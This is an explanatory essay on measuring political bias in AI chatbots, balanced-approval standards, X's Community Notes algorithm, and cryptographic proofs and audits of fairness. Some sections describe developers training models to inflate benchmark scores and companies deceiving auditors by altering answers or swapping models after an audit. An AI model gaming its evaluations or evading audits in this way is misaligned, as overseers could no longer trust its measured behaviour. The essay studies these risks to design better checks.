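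A neutrality score is also a poor guide to accuracy. In NewsBench, 91.1 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers contained no false claims, compared with 58.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's, although Claude did better on neutrality.

### Slants that a left-right scale misses

Most of these tests place answers on a left-right scale, so opposite slants can cancel out. In the Swedish study, Grok was about equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the main parties of the left and right. Yet it supported requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models were neutral on average. It also opposed a third legal gender, which the others tended to support. A summary giving only Grok's overall distance from each party would have left out both positions.

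Some disputes are not between left and right. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares how models analyse legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries. In 22.3 per cent of pairs, one Qwen model rejected the premise for one country but not the other. A user from the country it treated less favourably would have reason to complain, but no test that compares the treatment of Democrats and Republicans could detect the problem.

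Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured the probability that ten models assigned to political parties' texts in 37 languages, without using prompts or graders. They assumed that a fair model would assign every party's texts equal probability. The models assigned lower probabilities to far-right and nationalist texts than to social-democratic ones. This method avoids disputes over graders, but its definition of fairness is open to dispute, because a model would appear biased against a party with an unusual writing style.

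A political lean that a model shows in one task may not carry over to another. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat (2026) found that models' positions on ideological questionnaires did not significantly predict their errors in classifying political texts. Tests can also score the same behaviour in opposite ways. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* treats the repeated refusals of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer political quizzes as a sign that their safeguards worked, whereas OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal as a form of bias.

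### Training to the test

Anthropic published its prompts so that others could repeat the test, but this also lets developers train for it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new prompt pairs from the test's categories and task types, trained a model on them and measured the result with Anthropic's method. A high score after such training shows that the model has learned this kind of task, but does not show how it handles other kinds.

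Phan and colleagues showed that a developer can raise the score with little training. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for balanced framing and substantive help. Its score on Anthropic's prompts rose from 82 to 98 per cent, higher than any leading model they tested. Their training prompts differed substantially from Anthropic's, so this was not simple cheating. The trained model also came closer to valuing the lives of different racial groups equally, though they had not trained it to do so.

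However, the same model scored only 61.5 per cent on their own test of framing. It helped both sides almost equally often but described them differently in many pairs. Scores near 100 per cent also make it hard to tell good models from better ones.

Instructions can change a model's score without any further training. The Polarization Research Lab found that asking models to be neutral made them seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the models' framing became more consistent, but their helpfulness fell at roughly the same rate.

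### What a high score entitles a company to say

A score of 98 per cent on Anthropic's test means that a named grader judged a particular version of a model, with particular instructions, to have given similar help to both sides in nearly all of a published set of requests about American politics. That is useful evidence against one accusation, that the model helps one side more than the other when people ask it to make their case. An American agency that requests test results under the federal neutrality rules would need to know the version, instructions, requests and grader to interpret the score.

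The score is not enough for the company to claim that its model is politically neutral. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that people who ask Claude about politics should get comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses. The paired test mainly measures balance, mostly in single answers to short prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. It rightly qualified its claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 with "According to this evaluation", but a five-point lead needed a stronger check on the grader.

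Critics have to meet the same standard. The Post's figures support the claim that GPT-5.5 usually gave only left-leaning arguments when it had 30 words to answer each of those questions. They don't show that 80 per cent of ChatGPT's ordinary political answers are one-sided.

A company could support a broader claim by publishing the answers as well as the scores, so that opponents could judge the answers by their own definitions. If GPT-5.5 had leaned neither way under any of the definitions in the rerun, its critics would have had a much weaker case. Even then, an average over many topics would not settle a complaint about one answer. The reader who objects to the chatbot's sentence about voter impersonation could accept a score of 98 per cent and still think that this answer was in the other 2 per cent.

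## Impartiality as approval from both sides

The two readers of the chatbot's answer on voter identification want different things from a fair answer, so no company's definition of bias is likely to suit them both. A company could instead ask people on each side whether they approve of the answer. Surveys of perceived slant measure something similar, but a refusal to answer may have no slant and still please nobody. Stray proposed a standard called *maximum equal approval*. On a controversial topic, an AI system should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides.

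Stray rejected the simpler idea that a neutral system is one that never changes anyone's political opinions. A developer could train a system to avoid changing them, but the system would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might change a user's mind.

### The definition

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea. For a prompt x and a response y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval scores, from 0 to 1. A response is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other response scores higher with one side without scoring lower with the other. The maximum equal approval response is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂.

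Suppose a company tests five answers to the question of whether voters should have to show identification:

| Answer | Supporters' score | Opponents' score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for identification only | 0.76 | 0.44 | Yes |
| The case against only | 0.42 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Both cases at equal length | 0.68 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Both cases, plus the fact that recorded impersonation is rare | 0.58 | 0.71 | Yes |
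| "This is a complex issue on which people disagree" | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |

The last answer has equal scores, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer the third. The other four are on the frontier because switching from one to another always pleases one side more and the other less. Of these four, the third has the smallest gap between the two sides' scores, so it is the maximum equal approval response.

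On a graph with supporters' scores along the bottom and opponents' scores up the side, the frontier slopes down. The best response is where the frontier crosses the diagonal line of equal scores. They cross exactly once if small changes in wording shift approval only slightly and each side likes some response more than the other side does.

Choosing the response with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores can work poorly when there are only a few responses. Suppose one response scores 0.60 with one side and 0.62 with the other, and a second scores 0.80 and 0.61. This rule selects the first, although the second would raise one side's score by 0.20 and lower the other's by only 0.01. Choosing the response with the higher minimum score would avoid this. The two rules gave similar results in Stray and colleagues' data.

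### Testing the idea on 7,434 Americans

Stray and colleagues chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, that ranged from neutral to strongly charged. Five models gave their default response to every question. GPT-5.4 also wrote a response for each side and a balanced response, which gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length. There were 1,600 responses in total.

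Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and read one response on each, without knowing which model wrote it. They rated every response on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval across the 20 issues. "Conservative" and "liberal" refer to people's positions on each issue, because most participants held some of each.

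| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it was the maximum equal approval response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT-5.4) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
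| Llama Maverick default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Conservative case only (GPT-5.4) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| Liberal case only (GPT-5.4) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

On every issue, at least one kind of response scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is mild approval, since 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". The scores are not percentages of people who approved. Each issue's scores are averages over ten questions, and although about 186 people rated each kind of response on each issue, only about 19 rated any single response. The study is therefore better evidence about balanced responses in general than about a particular answer.

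Grok's default responses got almost equal scores from the two sides, but on 19 of the 20 issues another kind of response scored higher with one side and at least as high with the other. A company that reported only the gap between the sides would have made Grok's default responses look as good as the balanced response.

On average, each side's approval was less than 10 per cent lower for the balanced response than for one that argued that side's case. But the drop was 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". When participants rated fairness instead of approval, the average drop was 2 per cent or less, so some people apparently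 thought a balanced answer was fair but would rather have read their own side's case.

Few participants strongly disliked the balanced responses. Among those who did, 45 per cent of the critical comments were complaints that the responses were one-sided or unbalanced, even though they gave both sides equal space. This resembles the hostile media effect and suggests that some partisans will see bias in any answer that their opponents can accept.

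### Community Notes

The social network X already uses approval from opposing sides to decide which Community Notes to publish. Contributors write these short notes to correct posts or add context, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note to the public only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. AI systems now write many of the notes, and Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report that eight bots write half of them.

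Nobody tells X which side a contributor is on. The algorithm, first described in *Birdwatch* (2022), infers it from past ratings, which count as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n as:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generously the user tends to rate. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a single line, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everyone's viewpoint, and X's decision depends mainly on it.

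Suppose 80 left-leaning contributors have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning contributors have a viewpoint of 1. Let μ be 0.2, and assume everyone is equally generous, so i_u is 0.

| | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Average of all 100 | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

Note B would win an ordinary vote because most of the contributors lean left. But the formula attributes its popularity to viewpoint, and would give it the same i_n if there were 800 left-leaning contributors. The real algorithm also penalises large values of i_n more heavily than large viewpoint factors, so it attributes ratings to a note's general helpfulness only when viewpoint cannot explain them.

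According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to be published and counts as unhelpful at −0.08 or below. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives the same threshold for publication but −0.05 as the threshold for unhelpful notes. Note A would be published and Note B would not. Unlike maximum equal approval, which picks the best answer available, this rule publishes nothing if no note reaches 0.40.

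Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published only 10.85 per cent of Community Notes. The figure was 27.2 per cent for notes about scams, but 7.4 per cent for elections and 6.7 per cent for immigration. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the research company NewsGuard found that 93.1 per cent of the false election claims it studied on X had no note (*X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, The Straits Times, 2026).

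*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that published notes reduce a post's views, reposts, likes and replies, especially when they appear early. But a rule that publishes a note only when opponents agree on it will often leave false claims uncorrected on the subjects that divide them most. Approval from both sides also doesn't guarantee that a note is a fact check. Meta has replaced its US fact-checkers with a similar programme, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, found that some of its election notes were not fact checks.

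X also publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders who suspect it of suppressing one side's notes can check whether it follows its own rule. When Andreou and Sirivianos recalculated the notes' helpfulness, their figures almost perfectly separated the notes X had published from those it had rejected (0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

### Approval and accuracy

In the invented example, maximum equal approval rejects the answer that recorded impersonation is rare, even though it is true and relevant, because it loses more approval among supporters of identification laws than it gains among opponents. The same rule would accept a false statement that both sides liked.

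Stray and colleagues reply that they designed the standard for questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They add that most political controversies involve values, and that many apparent disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust. They also expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side and weak arguments from their own, which would push answers towards accuracy.

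Restricting the standard to values avoids the simplest counterexamples, but the two readers of the chatbot's answer disagree partly about whether a factual statement belongs in an answer about values. It is plausible that opponents will weed out errors when one side knows that a claim is false, but less plausible when neither side knows or when both would rather not hear the truth. Stray and colleagues leave this for future research. Until someone tests it, a company that uses the standard should check the facts separately.

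A vague answer might also please everyone. If both sides liked it best, it would be the maximum equal approval response, even if it contained little information. The definition excludes such an answer only if people prefer a more specific one, as they do in the invented example. Participants did complain about generic answers, but Stray and colleagues did not test a deliberately vague one.

### Choosing the sides

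Somebody has to decide who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues used two positions on each issue, taken from long-running opinion surveys. For issues with more positions, they suggest grouping people by their opinions. If there is room for k sides in a population of n people, their suggested method guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people with similar enough views. With 1,000 people and four sides, such a group would be guaranteed representation if it had 250 members, but not if it had 100.

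Averages can also hide small groups within a side. If 90 per cent of a side rate an answer 0.75 and the rest rate it 0.10, the average is 0.685, about the same as the balanced response received. The small group could be the people the policy affects most.

Stray and colleagues point out that any side that qualifies gets equal weight, however small it is, which helps minorities. Critics of formal equality object that treating a powerful side and a weak one alike preserves the powerful side's advantage. Stray and colleagues reply that the parties often disagree about which side has more power, and that favouring either would drive the other away from a shared source of information. They accept that equal approval will sometimes be the wrong standard, and that some positions, such as incitement to violence, should not be represented.

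Community Notes identifies opposing sides automatically, but X chose to model only one line of disagreement between them. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second, which they interpret as trust in institutions. They looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. Of these, X published 71.5 per cent of the notes that divided people least on the second line and 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may be less helpful, and adding the second line to the model would not by itself get them published. X would have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would be more lenient.

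Small communities can also have too few contributors for the rule to work. X published only 7.76 per cent of notes in Greek, which typically had about half as many ratings as other notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated a publication rate of 11.68 per cent for Greek notes, close to the rate for all notes.

### Harsh raters and tailored answers

Equal approval can reward the side that is harder to please. Suppose the two sides' scores for each answer on the frontier add up to 1.30, so that the fair point is 0.65 each. If one side then marks every answer down by 0.20, the scores will be equal only for an answer that it really rates at 0.75 and the other side rates at 0.55. A side might do this because it distrusts AI, or deliberately, to get an answer it prefers. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study had little reason to do it deliberately,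 because their ratings did not change what any chatbot would say. They would have a reason if a company used the ratings to train its model.

Community Notes partly addresses this problem with the term i_u, which adjusts for contributors who rate every note harshly. This adjustment would not stop a group from coordinating its ratings of particular notes. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations in which small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared.

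A company could also get more approval by telling each user what they want to hear. In the study, one-sided responses scored 0.74 and 0.75 with the people who agreed with them, compared with 0.68 and 0.69 for the balanced response. A chatbot that guessed each user's position and argued for it could therefore get higher scores from both sides than the balanced response did. High approval from a company's own users is thus poor evidence of impartiality unless people on both sides have rated the same answers. Stray and colleagues' definition requires both sides to judge the same answers because they want opponents to share a source that both trust.

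### If neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers can only approximate neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Moderate views are political positions too, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions or predict all the consequences of an answer. Models also learn from biased human material, and a model that is neutral on average may still sometimes give a biased answer.

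They propose eight approximations, each with a cost:

| Approximation | What it involves | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The system gives related facts instead of an answer | Stating current policy can look like endorsing it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The system presents every reasonable view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
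| Output transparency | The system labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The system treats users and similar topics alike | The system can't tailor answers to users' needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's politics | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's biases | The biases remain |
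| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases compete | Contradictory answers may confuse users |

These approximations can conflict. Reflective neutrality, for example, is the tailoring that Stray and colleagues want to avoid, and their balanced response is a form of reasonable pluralism. The choice between them also depends on which questions are open to debate. Fisher and colleagues thought a model should answer directly when asked about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, presented several viewpoints on 68.8 per cent of these questions, while GPT-4o usually answered directly. A critic who considers some of those rights debatable would prefer Claude's answers.

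The argument succeeds against a claim to be neutral in every respect, but it is much weaker against a claim of impartiality in Gert's sense, which is limited to a stated respect and a stated group. A chatbot whose answers favor tolerance can still give two parties equal help with their speeches, and a paired test can show whether it does. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that some limited forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

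### Who has reason to be convinced

Approval scores are direct evidence that an answer is acceptable to the people who rated it, and good evidence that similar people would accept it. They do not show that the answer is free of influence, since raters see only the text, not what produced it. A company that wants a chatbot both sides will use still has good reason to rely on approval scores. In the study, people who approved of a response were also more likely to trust the AI system and say they would use it again.

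The scores may also matter to a person who distrusts the company. A supporter of identification laws might dismiss the company's assurances but take notice if several hundred other supporters had read the answer and approved of it. She would need to believe they were real supporters and that the company had not picked a favourable sample. Stray and colleagues did not test whether learning the scores changes anyone's opinion of an answer.

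She also has no obligation to accept other people's approval. The raters judged answers they had already read, which is different from agreeing in advance to accept whatever a procedure produces. And someone who believes the other side's case on abortion should not appear at all will think the raters were wrong to approve a balanced answer.

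## What proofs and audits can verify

Approval scores can't show whether an AI system follows the rules its maker published, so a critic may still suspect that it doesn't. Cryptography can address part of this suspicion by letting the maker prove that it applied one fixed rule to everyone, and prove some facts about the rule's effects, without revealing the rule. Audits can test a wider range of claims, but with less certainty, and the company under audit may try to cheat.

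### One rule for everyone

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Suppose a tax office uses secret software to choose which returns to investigate. If it published the software, tax evaders would learn what to avoid, and a taxpayer under investigation could still wonder whether the software had picked her or an official had singled her out.

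"Accountable Algorithms" proposed a more limited goal, *procedural regularity*, which means that an office makes every decision under one set of rules, applied consistently. The office must fix the rules before it sees the cases, and each decision must be reproducible from the rules and the facts of the case.

The office first publishes a *commitment* to its rule. It feeds the rule and a long secret random number into a public formula, which produces a short string of characters, and it prints the string in a newspaper. Nobody can work out the rule from the string. The random number prevents a taxpayer from guessing likely rules and testing each one against the string. The office also can't find a different rule that fits the string. If a court later demands the rule, the office hands over the rule and the random number, and the court runs the formula to check that they produce the published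 string.

The office might still seal gibberish or refuse to open the envelope. The public would then know that the office had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. The office can avoid this problem with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The office seals the rule, a taxpayer's return and the decision in separate commitments, then proves that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed return, gives the sealed decision. If it uses the same sealed rule in every proof, the public knows that one rule decided all the cases, although nobody outside the office has seen the rule or anyone's return.

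Random selection needs an extra step, because the office could keep drawing lots until it liked the result. Kroll and colleagues recommend software that calculates all its random choices from one recorded starting number, the *seed*, so that an overseer can replay the selection. Nobody with an interest in the result may control the seed. For example, the office could commit to a secret random number, then add the result of a public dice roll to get the seed.

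A chatbot's maker could also commit cryptographically to its model and system prompt before an election campaign and later prove that a contested answer came from them. Critics of a closed chatbot would then have less reason to worry that it had changed since they tested it.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't guarantee that a rule is good policy. A tax office that investigated everyone who donated to the opposition would meet that standard if it fixed the rule in advance and always followed it, but those donors would rightly object to the rule itself.

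### How a proof can convince without revealing

Someone can prove something about a rule without revealing the rule, and a simple game shows how this can work. Anna has two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and then shows them to Anna, who says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he never learns which one is red.

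The game has the two properties that matter most in a zero-knowledge proof. *Soundness* means that someone who tries to prove a false statement will almost certainly fail, however they cheat. *Zero knowledge* means that the checker learns only that the statement is true. In a proof about an AI system, calculations replace the balls. The checker poses random mathematical challenges, and the maker can reliably meet them only if the sealed numbers fit together as it claims.

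Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, describe a complete protocol for proving that a secret model meets a test of fairness. Suppose a lender wants to prove that the shares of two groups that it approves for loans differ by no more than a published bound. The protocol then works as follows:

1. The lender commits to its model and to a set of example cases. It proves that the gap between the groups' approval rates is within the bound on those cases.
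2. Each new applicant signs her application, and the lender signs its answer. She sends the auditor a commitment to both, which tells the auditor nothing about her.
3. The lender later commits to its records of all the applications and answers, and proves that the gap across those records is within the bound.
4. The auditor picks records at random from each group. For each one, the lender proves that the sealed model gives the recorded answer and that the record matches the applicant's commitment.

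If the protocol stopped after the first step, the lender could choose easy example cases, or use one model for the proof and another for its customers. The later steps detect both tricks. The signatures also help the auditor work out who lied if a record doesn't match.

The lender doesn't have to prove every answer. To shift the measured gap by an amount ε, it has to falsify at least a share ε/2 of one group's answers or records. Each random check in that group therefore has at least an ε/2 chance of finding a false one. If the auditor checks ν records per group, the lender escapes with a probability of at most (1 − ε/2)^ν. Franzese and colleagues recommend checking 7,600 records in total, or 3,800 per group:

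| Amount by which the lender distorts the gap | Chance of escaping, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 5 in a billion |
| 0.5 percentage points | 7 in 100,000 |
| 0.25 percentage points | 9 in 1,000 |

These chances are the same whether the lender has 10,000 customers or 10 million. In tests on a laptop, an applicant waited about a quarter of a second for an answer, and the audit of a simple model took about 83 minutes.

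The protocol has weaknesses that cryptography doesn't remove. Franzese and colleagues assume that the lender, the auditor and the applicants don't conspire, and that all the applicants are real and describe themselves truthfully. A lender that invented thousands of well-treated applicants could narrow the gap in its records without treating anyone better.

### Three systems that prove different things

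Makers could describe several existing systems as proofs of fairness, but the systems prove different statements. One of the earlier ones, *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), gives each customer a certificate about her own case. The certificate is a distance. If a loan applicant's certificate is 0.3, the model would make the same decision about anyone whose other details were within 0.3 of hers, whatever that person's race or sex. To calculate the distance, the lender goes through every possible combination of the sensitive features and works out, for each one, how far the applicant's other details would have to move before the decision changed. It then takes the shortest of these distances, or a slightly lower figure that is easier to prove.

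This certificate requires no data about other customers. It would rule out a direct effect of the applicant's race on the decision, but not an effect of her postcode, which might stand in for race. Generating a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average for one credit dataset, using tiny networks. According to Franzese and colleagues, a network with only 130 parameters needed about four minutes per customer.

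A lender can pass OATH's test in a way that would make it fail FairProof's. OATH narrows the gap in approval rates between two groups by giving each its own score threshold. Suppose the lender requires a score of 600 from group A and 580 from group B. An applicant who scores 590 gets a loan only if she is in group B. The approval rates are close because the lender takes group membership into account, so FairProof could not truthfully certify that membership made no difference to her result. Both proofs would be sound, but people who disagree about whether fairness means equal approval rates or equal treatment would still disagree about whether the lender is fair.

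Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, avoid running the model on individual cases at all. They calculate a fairness score from the model's weights and a few statistics about the population, which might come from a census. The score is an upper limit on the gap between the groups' average outputs. The simplest model they cover multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. For this model:

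fairness score = 0.25 × |sum of wᵢδᵢ| + 0.5 × sum of |wᵢ|Δᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight on feature i, δᵢ is the difference between the groups' averages for that feature, and Δᵢ is the furthest anyone's value is from their own group's average. The figure 0.25 is the most the final conversion can change the output per unit change in the total.

The method is fast because the lender doesn't have to prove thousands of separate decisions. Zhang and colleagues proved the score of a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on a laptop. But the score can be too high to be useful. Suppose a model has one feature with a weight of 2, the groups' averages differ by 0.5, and nobody is more than 3 from their group's average. The first part of the formula gives 0.25 and the second gives 3, for a score of 3.25. The gap can never be more than 1, so a proof that it is at most 3.25 adds no information.

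Zhang and colleagues tested neural networks for fairness and computed scores ranging from about 10 to about 2,000. They acknowledge that finding tight limits is an open problem, and suggest using the scores to compare models of the same design. On each dataset, the fairer networks got lower scores, but sometimes only slightly lower. On an income dataset, a network with a true gap of 9.5 percentage points scored 57.0, and one with a gap of 0.7 points scored 54.8. A company that advertised a proof of fairness on this basis would be describing its calculation truthfully but telling customers almost nothing about the gap.

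| | FairProof | OATH | FairZK |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker proves | Sensitive features don't affect a person's decision | The gap between two groups is within a bound | The maker calculated an upper limit on the gap correctly |
| Which data the proof concerns | One person's details | Example cases, then real customers' records | Summary statistics about a population |
| Largest neural network | 130 parameters | 42.5 million parameters (estimated) | 47 million parameters |
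| Time | About 1 to 4 minutes per person | Under 10 seconds per record for the largest network (estimated) | 343 seconds for the largest network |

OATH gives the best evidence about how a lender treats its customers as a whole, because its proof covers the decisions they actually received. FairProof gives an individual customer better evidence about her own case, if the model is small enough.

### Proofs about language models

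The models behind chatbots are much larger than any of these networks. Zhang and colleagues cite a system, zkLLM, that uses graphics processors to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in 15 minutes. At that speed, proving the 7,600 answers that OATH checks would take 79 days on one machine. The work could be split among many machines, but larger models would require more computation.

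Fifteen minutes is too long to wait for every answer, but it might be acceptable for a few contested ones. Suppose a newspaper publishes a one-sided answer about voter identification and an AI company denies that its chatbot wrote it. If the company had committed to its model, system prompt and random choices in advance, it could prove what the chatbot would have answered. A company could also agree to prove a random sample of its answers, as the lender does in OATH.

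Proving that a chatbot is even-handed would be harder than proving a gap in approval rates, because someone has to score the answers. A company that wanted to prove its chatbot scored 98 per cent for even-handedness could commit to both the chatbot and the grading model, then prove that it ran both correctly. That would rule out altered answers and invented grades. But a critic who thought the grader shared the chatbot's slant could still object to the score.

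### What no proof covers

Before a maker can prove that a statistic lies within a bound, somebody has to choose the statistic and the bound. OATH uses a gap of 15 percentage points as an example. A lender with a gap of 14 points could prove it met this bound, but a critic who thought any gap above 5 points was unfair would learn only that the gap was no more than 15. Mathematics can't determine which bound they should use, and no system can satisfy every criterion when the criteria conflict.

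Proofs about error rates also need labels. A company could prove that its risk score has equal false positive rates on a sealed set of court records, but the proof would treat every recorded arrest as correct. A critic who disputes the arrests could accept the proof and still reject the company's conclusion.

The choice of people in the data can matter just as much. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on people in California to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women in its predictions was 1 percentage point. When they measured the gap using people from other states, their results were wrong by 13 points on average. A company that proved its model fair with national statistics could therefore be badly wrong about a local bank's customers, even though its proof was sound.

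Kim (2017) made a related objection to Kroll and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. This is a good reason not to treat a proof of procedural regularity as a proof of fairness. The proof is still useful, because a critic who accepts it no longer has to wonder whether the company secretly used another rule.

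### What an audit can establish

An auditor can test a system of any size without seeing inside it, as long as the company answers questions. The precision of the results depends on the number of tests. Suppose an auditor takes random samples of 1,000 people from each of two groups, and the system approves about half of each sample. The margin of error for the gap, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

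1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,000) = 0.044

The auditor therefore knows the gap only to within about 4.4 percentage points either way. If the measured gap is 3 points, the true gap could be zero or 7 points. To reduce the margin to 1 point, the auditor would need about 19,200 people per group.

Paired tests can detect much smaller effects, because the two applications in a pair are identical except for the group. Suppose the auditor submits 3,000 pairs and the system makes the same decision on both applications in every pair. If group membership changed the decision in 0.1 per cent of cases, the chance of seeing no change in 3,000 pairs would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

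That is strong evidence, but a rate of 0.1 per cent could still mean 1,000 changed decisions among a million applicants. The result also applies only to inputs like those the auditor tested. A chatbot that slanted its answers about a single local referendum could pass a test of 3,000 paired questions about national politics, and a hiring system that ignored applicants' names might still react to the name of a women's college.

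### Auditing a company that may cheat

Both calculations assume that the company treats the auditor like everyone else, but companies haven't always done so. Volkswagen, for example, designed its engine-control software to defeat emissions tests. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, which Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements before the regulators could find them.

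A company may need to change very few answers to mislead an auditor. Suppose an audit covers 200 people from each of two groups, and the gap between the groups is one percentage point above the permitted limit. Godinot and colleagues point out that changing two answers is enough to hide the excess.

The company could also answer every question honestly and then replace the model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated in August 2026 how much an audit can guarantee against this. They assume that the new model must agree with the old one about everyone the auditor checked, because the auditor would notice a change, but can decide all other cases in any way. If the auditor can check B people, the company can always widen the gap between the groups by at least:

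(N − B) / size of the larger group

Here N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, the audited model accepts 500 from each, and the company wants to favour group A. It could accept the 500 people the model rejected in group A and reject the 500 it accepted in group B, so N is 1,000. If the auditor checks 400 of these people, the company can still reverse the other 600 decisions and create a gap of 60 percentage points. The audit found no gap, but it guarantees only that the gap will not exceed 60 points.

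Even this guarantee holds only if everyone the auditor checks is someone whose decision the company would want to reverse. An auditor who also wants a good estimate of the original gap has to check a more representative sample. If the 400 people include 200 from each group, and the sample's estimate of the gap may be off by up to 5 points, Verma and colleagues' formula gives a possible increase of 79 points.

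These figures describe the worst case. A real lender that reversed 600 decisions arbitrarily would probably lose money on bad loans. A simple model may also be unable to produce the pattern of decisions the company wants, although very large neural networks can memorise almost any pattern. When Verma and colleagues tested logistic regression and neural networks, the gap always widened by less than the theoretical figure. Larger audits reduced the room for manipulation but never eliminated it.

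Commitments can remove most of this problem. If the company commits to a model before the audit, and proves that the audited answers and a random sample of its later decisions all came from that model, it can't make many secret changes afterwards. The auditor's uncertainty then comes mainly from sampling, so 1,000 people per group would again be enough to measure the gap to within 4.4 points. An audit and a proof are more useful together than alone, because the audit can measure things that would take too much computation to prove, and the proof links the result to the system people use.

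### Secret knowledge and secret questions

When a company won't supply proofs, an auditor can use private knowledge to catch altered answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who knows the correct answers to some cases. For a social network's moderation system, these might include posts that any reasonable filter would allow. If the company changes its answers to make two groups look equally treated, some of the changed answers will probably be wrong. Unusually many errors on the known cases suggest manipulation.

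The auditor has to keep these cases secret. The researchers proved that a company that knows exactly what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. The auditor's own labels must also be reliable. If an honest company and the auditor disagree about which posts are harmful, the auditor may mistake the disagreement for cheating.

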